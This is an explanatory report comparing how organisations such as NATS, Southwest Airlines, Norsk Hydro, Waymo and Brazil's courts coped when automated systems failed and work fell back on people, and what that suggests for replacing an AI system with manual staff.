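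Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had a more mixed experience. On 19 March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) hit its computers around the world. The company refused to pay and switched its plants to manual operation where it could. Its smelters kept running at close to normal output, with more manual work. The division that presses hot aluminium into shapes for cars and windows produced about half its normal output in the first days and 70 to 80% after a week. But the division's unit for building systems, such as façades, almost stopped.

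The difference probably came from how much workers at each plant needed to know about its customers. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas a press operator has to know which shape to make, how long to cut it and who ordered it. Workers at some plants relied on paper copies of orders, and some retired employees came back to help run the lines the old way. Hydro took several weeks to rebuild its computers from backups, and longer for some administrative systems. The attack delayed its quarterly results by more than a month and cost it roughly $70 million.

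### Sixty flight plans an hour

The best record of manual and automatic rates comes from British air traffic control. On 28 August 2023, a busy bank holiday, software at NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included a navigation point coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, but Deauville in France has the same code. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and shut down too. This took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

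Staff began typing in flight data by hand. The software typically processed about 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, and the staff could enter about 60. They had seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans the software rejected. Each terminal handled one plan every seven minutes, so matching the software would have taken 93.

Controllers could carry on at first because their system held the next four hours of flight data. But this data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so staff gave priority to updating flights already in the air. At 11:00, two and a half hours into the failure, a new limit allowed 360 flights an hour into UK airspace, about three-quarters of the expected demand. NATS lowered the limit to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. The final limit was half the number of plans staff could type in an hour, largely because updating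 aircraft already on their way took much of their time.

The staff kept the operation safe, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. Staff also identified 365 flights that could safely fly in addition to those the limits allowed, and about 75% of the day's planned flights operated. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

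A repair ended the disruption. NATS engineers spent four hours restarting software and hardware, and one of them, who was on call at home, took an hour and a half to reach the site. When they finally contacted the manufacturer, its engineers found a solution within about half an hour, by the manufacturer's own estimate. A messaging system had been resending the same flight plan after every restart, and they only had to set that plan aside. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last limits ended at 18:03.

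In tests the following year, NATS found that the 2018 version of the software would have passed the troublesome flight plan to a person and carried on with the others. The manufacturer left out that check when it rewrote the software in 2021. People could have dealt with that one plan in a few minutes, but they could not keep up with all the rest.

NATS estimated that about 200 more staff, working around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the software's capacity for £10.75 million a year. The review panel agreed with NATS that neither cost nor safety justified this. The cost argument is close. If the extra staff could have prevented the whole loss, they would have paid for themselves as long as such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years, and the software had been in use for only five. But most of the savings would have gone to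 airlines and passengers, not to NATS. The safety argument is stronger, because NATS expected more errors from so much manual typing, and a wrong flight plan can endanger an aircraft. NATS could also prepare for the next failure more cheaply by calling the manufacturer sooner.

### Records that fell behind

Southwest Airlines, which flew about 4,000 flights a day, lost track of its crews in December 2022. A winter storm that began on 21 December made it cancel almost all its flights at Denver and then at Chicago Midway. A quarter of its crews start work at those two airports. These crews usually fly around the country for three days at a time, so those who never left Denver were missing from later flights in other cities.

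Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, testified to a US Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the scheduling software never stopped working. The schedulers could not record changes to crews' assignments fast enough, and the software could not reassign anyone without up-to-date records. According to Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, he explained that once the system was behind, the airline had no way to catch up.

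Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that schedulers had to track crews by hand and that pilots waited on the phone for hours to report their locations. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews.

A small shortage of schedulers can cause a collapse like this because each change they miss creates more work. In an invented example, suppose an airline has 1,000 new changes a day and its schedulers can handle 900. Suppose also that each missed change causes another the next day, because the crew is now in the wrong city for its next flight. The backlog would grow from 100 on the first day to 300, 700 and then 1,500 on the fourth, compared with 400 if missed changes caused no extra work. On the fifth day the schedulers would face 4,000 changes, although just over a tenth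 more capacity at the start would have prevented any backlog.

On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This reduced the number of new changes and removed many old ones, because a cancelled flight no longer needs a crew. The airline flew a full schedule on 30 December. Murray objected that it had made the cuts "with an axe", that nearly all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned, and that cancelling them separated more crews from their aircraft. Neither man was neutral, since Watterson was defending his own company and Murray's union had been complaining about the software for years. The quick return to a full schedule suggests that Watterson was right to make a deep cut, though a more careful one might have saved some flights. The disruption led to 16,900 cancelled flights and stranded over two million passengers,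 according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

Wall Street had a slower version of this problem in the late 1960s. Average trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 6 million shares a day in 1965 to about 13 million in 1968. Brokers still settled trades by delivering paper certificates, and their clerks could not keep up. Firms hurriedly hired new clerks, whose mistakes took up other people's time. Some rushed to install computers, which also went wrong.

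The exchange shortened its trading hours to give the clerks time to catch up. For several weeks from January 1968, it closed at 2 pm instead of 3:30 pm. From June until the end of the year it closed on most Wednesdays, which cut a normal week's trading from 27.5 hours to 22. This did not clear the backlog, and in December the value of shares that brokers had failed to deliver on time reached about $4 billion, the highest figure of the crisis. The exchange could not limit the number of orders, and investors could place their Wednesday orders on Thursday instead.

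Normal hours did not return until May 1970, after share prices and trading had fallen. More than 100 brokerage firms had failed or merged by the end of the crisis. The lasting solution was more automation. The industry later set up a central depository, which recorded changes of ownership without moving paper. Most of the clerks' work had never been automated, so the crisis is weak evidence about handing work back to people, but it does show how long clerks can stay behind when new work keeps arriving.

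### When every car asks for help

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco are the only one of the seven cases in which the automated system was an AI. When a car encounters something unusual, Waymo's staff answer its queries. The car still does the driving, so people are a fallback only for single decisions.

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 electricity customers in the city and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and Waymo said that "a concentrated spike in these requests" caused a backlog, according to a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and blocked traffic, including other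 Waymo cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also disrupted the mobile phone networks that the cars need to reach the staff.

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made or how many staff answered them, but an invented example shows how quickly such a team can become too small. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can answer 120 questions an hour, so ten people are enough. If the power goes out and each car then has a question after every five minutes of driving, ten people can still answer only 1,200 questions an hour, so each car gets an answer every 50 minutes on average. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 45, which means about 900 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment.

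The team would have looked large enough on an ordinary day, because the cars had different problems at different times. Planners therefore need to know what happens when every machine needs help for the same reason.

Waymo suspended the service, and Centro's *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025) reports that it resumed once most of the affected area had power. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo nevertheless announced a software update to help the cars handle power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars send fewer queries during a power cut, the same staff can answer them. Updating the software is probably cheaper than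 keeping 100 people ready for a rare event, but it also means relying on the software's decisions when the streets are most confusing.

### Moving the deadline

During the Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, some institutions coped by reducing the work instead of finding people to do it. Brazil's electronic court filing systems still worked, but lawyers had trouble logging in. The Supreme Federal Court's system, for example, emails each lawyer a code, and many could not open their email, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Pane da Microsoft* explains.

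The chief justice suspended procedural deadlines nationwide for 12 and 13 November at the request of the national bar association, with deadlines resuming on Monday 16 November. Judges could consider other cases individually if someone proved that the outage had affected them, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Fachin suspende contagem de prazos processuais em todo País após falhas técnicas* (2026). Hiring clerks to accept documents on paper would have made little sense for two days. A late document usually does harm only because a deadline has passed, and the courts had the authority to move the deadline.

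Peter Pentz, a wine producer in South Africa, said the Outlook outage had stopped order processing, shipments and some production while he was preparing for the Christmas season, according to Correio Braziliense's *Apagão do Outlook* (2026). England's health service continued with appointments, and schools asked parents to telephone.

The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept a small manual service. Residents could pay bills at its counter but not online, and they could not submit some applications. When Microsoft began restoring its services, the council kept its own online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. All of them were working by the afternoon of Monday 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

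The checks were sensible because a payment may have gone through even if the connection failed. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital whose AI agent orders supplies just before an outage. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent orders everything again when the connection returns. If staff have already confirmed the first order by telephone, someone has to enter that in the agent's records before it restarts. An organisation that takes work back from an AI therefore needs a way to tell it what people did while it was off.

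According to The Rio Times' *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Outage* (2026), which cites internal memos, Microsoft engineers are working on "load shedding", which means turning away less important traffic in future emergencies so that essential services keep running. The memos set a target of resolving worldwide failures within an hour, compared with about 24 hours for this outage.

### The cases side by side

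| Case | Normal volume | Volume by hand | What the organisation cut | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, 1968–70 | About 13 million shares a day in 1968 | Most trades, many of them late | Trading hours | Over two years | Less trading; later, a central depository |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers affected | All of them | Remote control of substations | Up to 6 hours without power, months of some manual switching | Crews closed the breakers |
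| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Full production | Near normal in smelters, about half in pressing at first, almost none in building systems | Some production, office work | Weeks, longer for some systems | Computers rebuilt from backups |
| Southwest Airlines, 2022 | About 4,000 flights a day | No figure published | Two-thirds of flights for 3 days | 9 days | Deep cuts, then a restart with crews in place |
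| UK air traffic control, 2023 | About 800 flight plans an hour | About 60 an hour | Flights, down to a limit of 30 an hour | 6 hours by hand, 7 hours of limits | Engineers set one flight plan aside |
| Waymo, 2025 | No figure published | No figure published | The whole San Francisco service | About a day | Return of power |
| Brazil's courts, 2026 | Deadlines in all courts | No extra manual work | Two days of deadlines | 2 working days | Return of email and a fixed restart date |
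| Hamilton council, 2026 | Counter and online services | Counter only | Online payments, some applications | About 3 days | Checks on each service |

(The last two rows both concern the Microsoft outage.)

### Why some fallbacks worked

People did best where they could still operate the equipment directly. A crew at a Ukrainian substation could see whether a breaker was open, close it, and know that the job was done. Southwest had crews who were mostly willing to fly, but its schedulers could locate them only through records that were already wrong or a jammed telephone line. If the claims agency lost its AI, its clerks would be in the schedulers' position, because a claim exists only as a record. They would need a copy of the records that they could read and trust without the AI.

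Experienced staff helped in Ukraine and at Hydro, as they did after the American controllers' strike of 1981. But Southwest's schedulers also knew their jobs, and NATS staff entered flight data by hand even on ordinary days, yet neither group could keep up because there was too much to do. People seem to need experience to do the work at all, but how much they get through then depends on the staffing ratio.

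That is why managers' permission to shrink the service mattered so much, and why the timing of the cuts mattered too. NATS limited flights two and a half hours after its software stopped, while controllers still had usable data. Southwest made its deep cut five days after the storm began, when its records were already in disorder. It had cancelled thousands of flights before then, but often at the last minute, and each late cancellation added to the schedulers' work. A planned cut of the same size would have left them with much less to sort out. As Wall Street found, an organisation also has to reduce the work itself, not just the hours in which it accepts new work.

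It also helped if people knew when the disruption would end. Brazil's lawyers knew on Friday that their deadlines would start running again on Monday. Airlines affected by the NATS failure couldn't find out how long the repair would take, and some cancelled flights for the rest of the day. When NATS lifted the last limits that evening, much of the reopened airspace went unused. At 20:30 it expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with about 20 normally.

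There are too few cases to tell how much each of these four conditions mattered, or whether another explanation fits just as well. Ukraine's crews, for instance, had both physical controls and experience, so it is unclear which mattered more to their success. The cases also come from failures large enough to attract journalists or official inquiries. Public records would probably not include an office that switched to paper for a morning and managed well, or a small firm that closed because it could not manage on paper.

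### Conventional software and short outages

Most of these failures involved conventional software, which follows fixed steps. Engineers could examine NATS's flight-plan software, find the missing check and prove in tests that an older version would not have failed. An AI's mistake may be harder to trace. But an AI might correctly handle two places that share a code, so these cases do not show that AI would fail more often.

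The staff in these cases had also lost less skill than people might after years of relying on AI. Hydro could call on retired workers who remembered running the lines by hand, but a plant that had used AI since it opened would have no such workers.

In each case except Wall Street's crisis, the worst disruption lasted from a few hours to a few weeks. The AI outages of 3 September 2026 were even shorter. People can work overtime for nine days, and customers will forgive a website that is closed for a weekend. But we can infer little from this about a year of manual work, in which tired staff would leave and postponed work would become urgent.

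In nearly all these incidents, people also expected to get the original system or a repaired version back. That made it reasonable to cancel flights, suspend deadlines or work from paper for a while. If the claims agency turned off its AI because it no longer trusted the system, engineers might need months to find out what was wrong, and they might decide never to turn it on again. The agency could still suspend its deadlines, as Brazil's courts did, but it could not tell clinics when the deadlines would resume.
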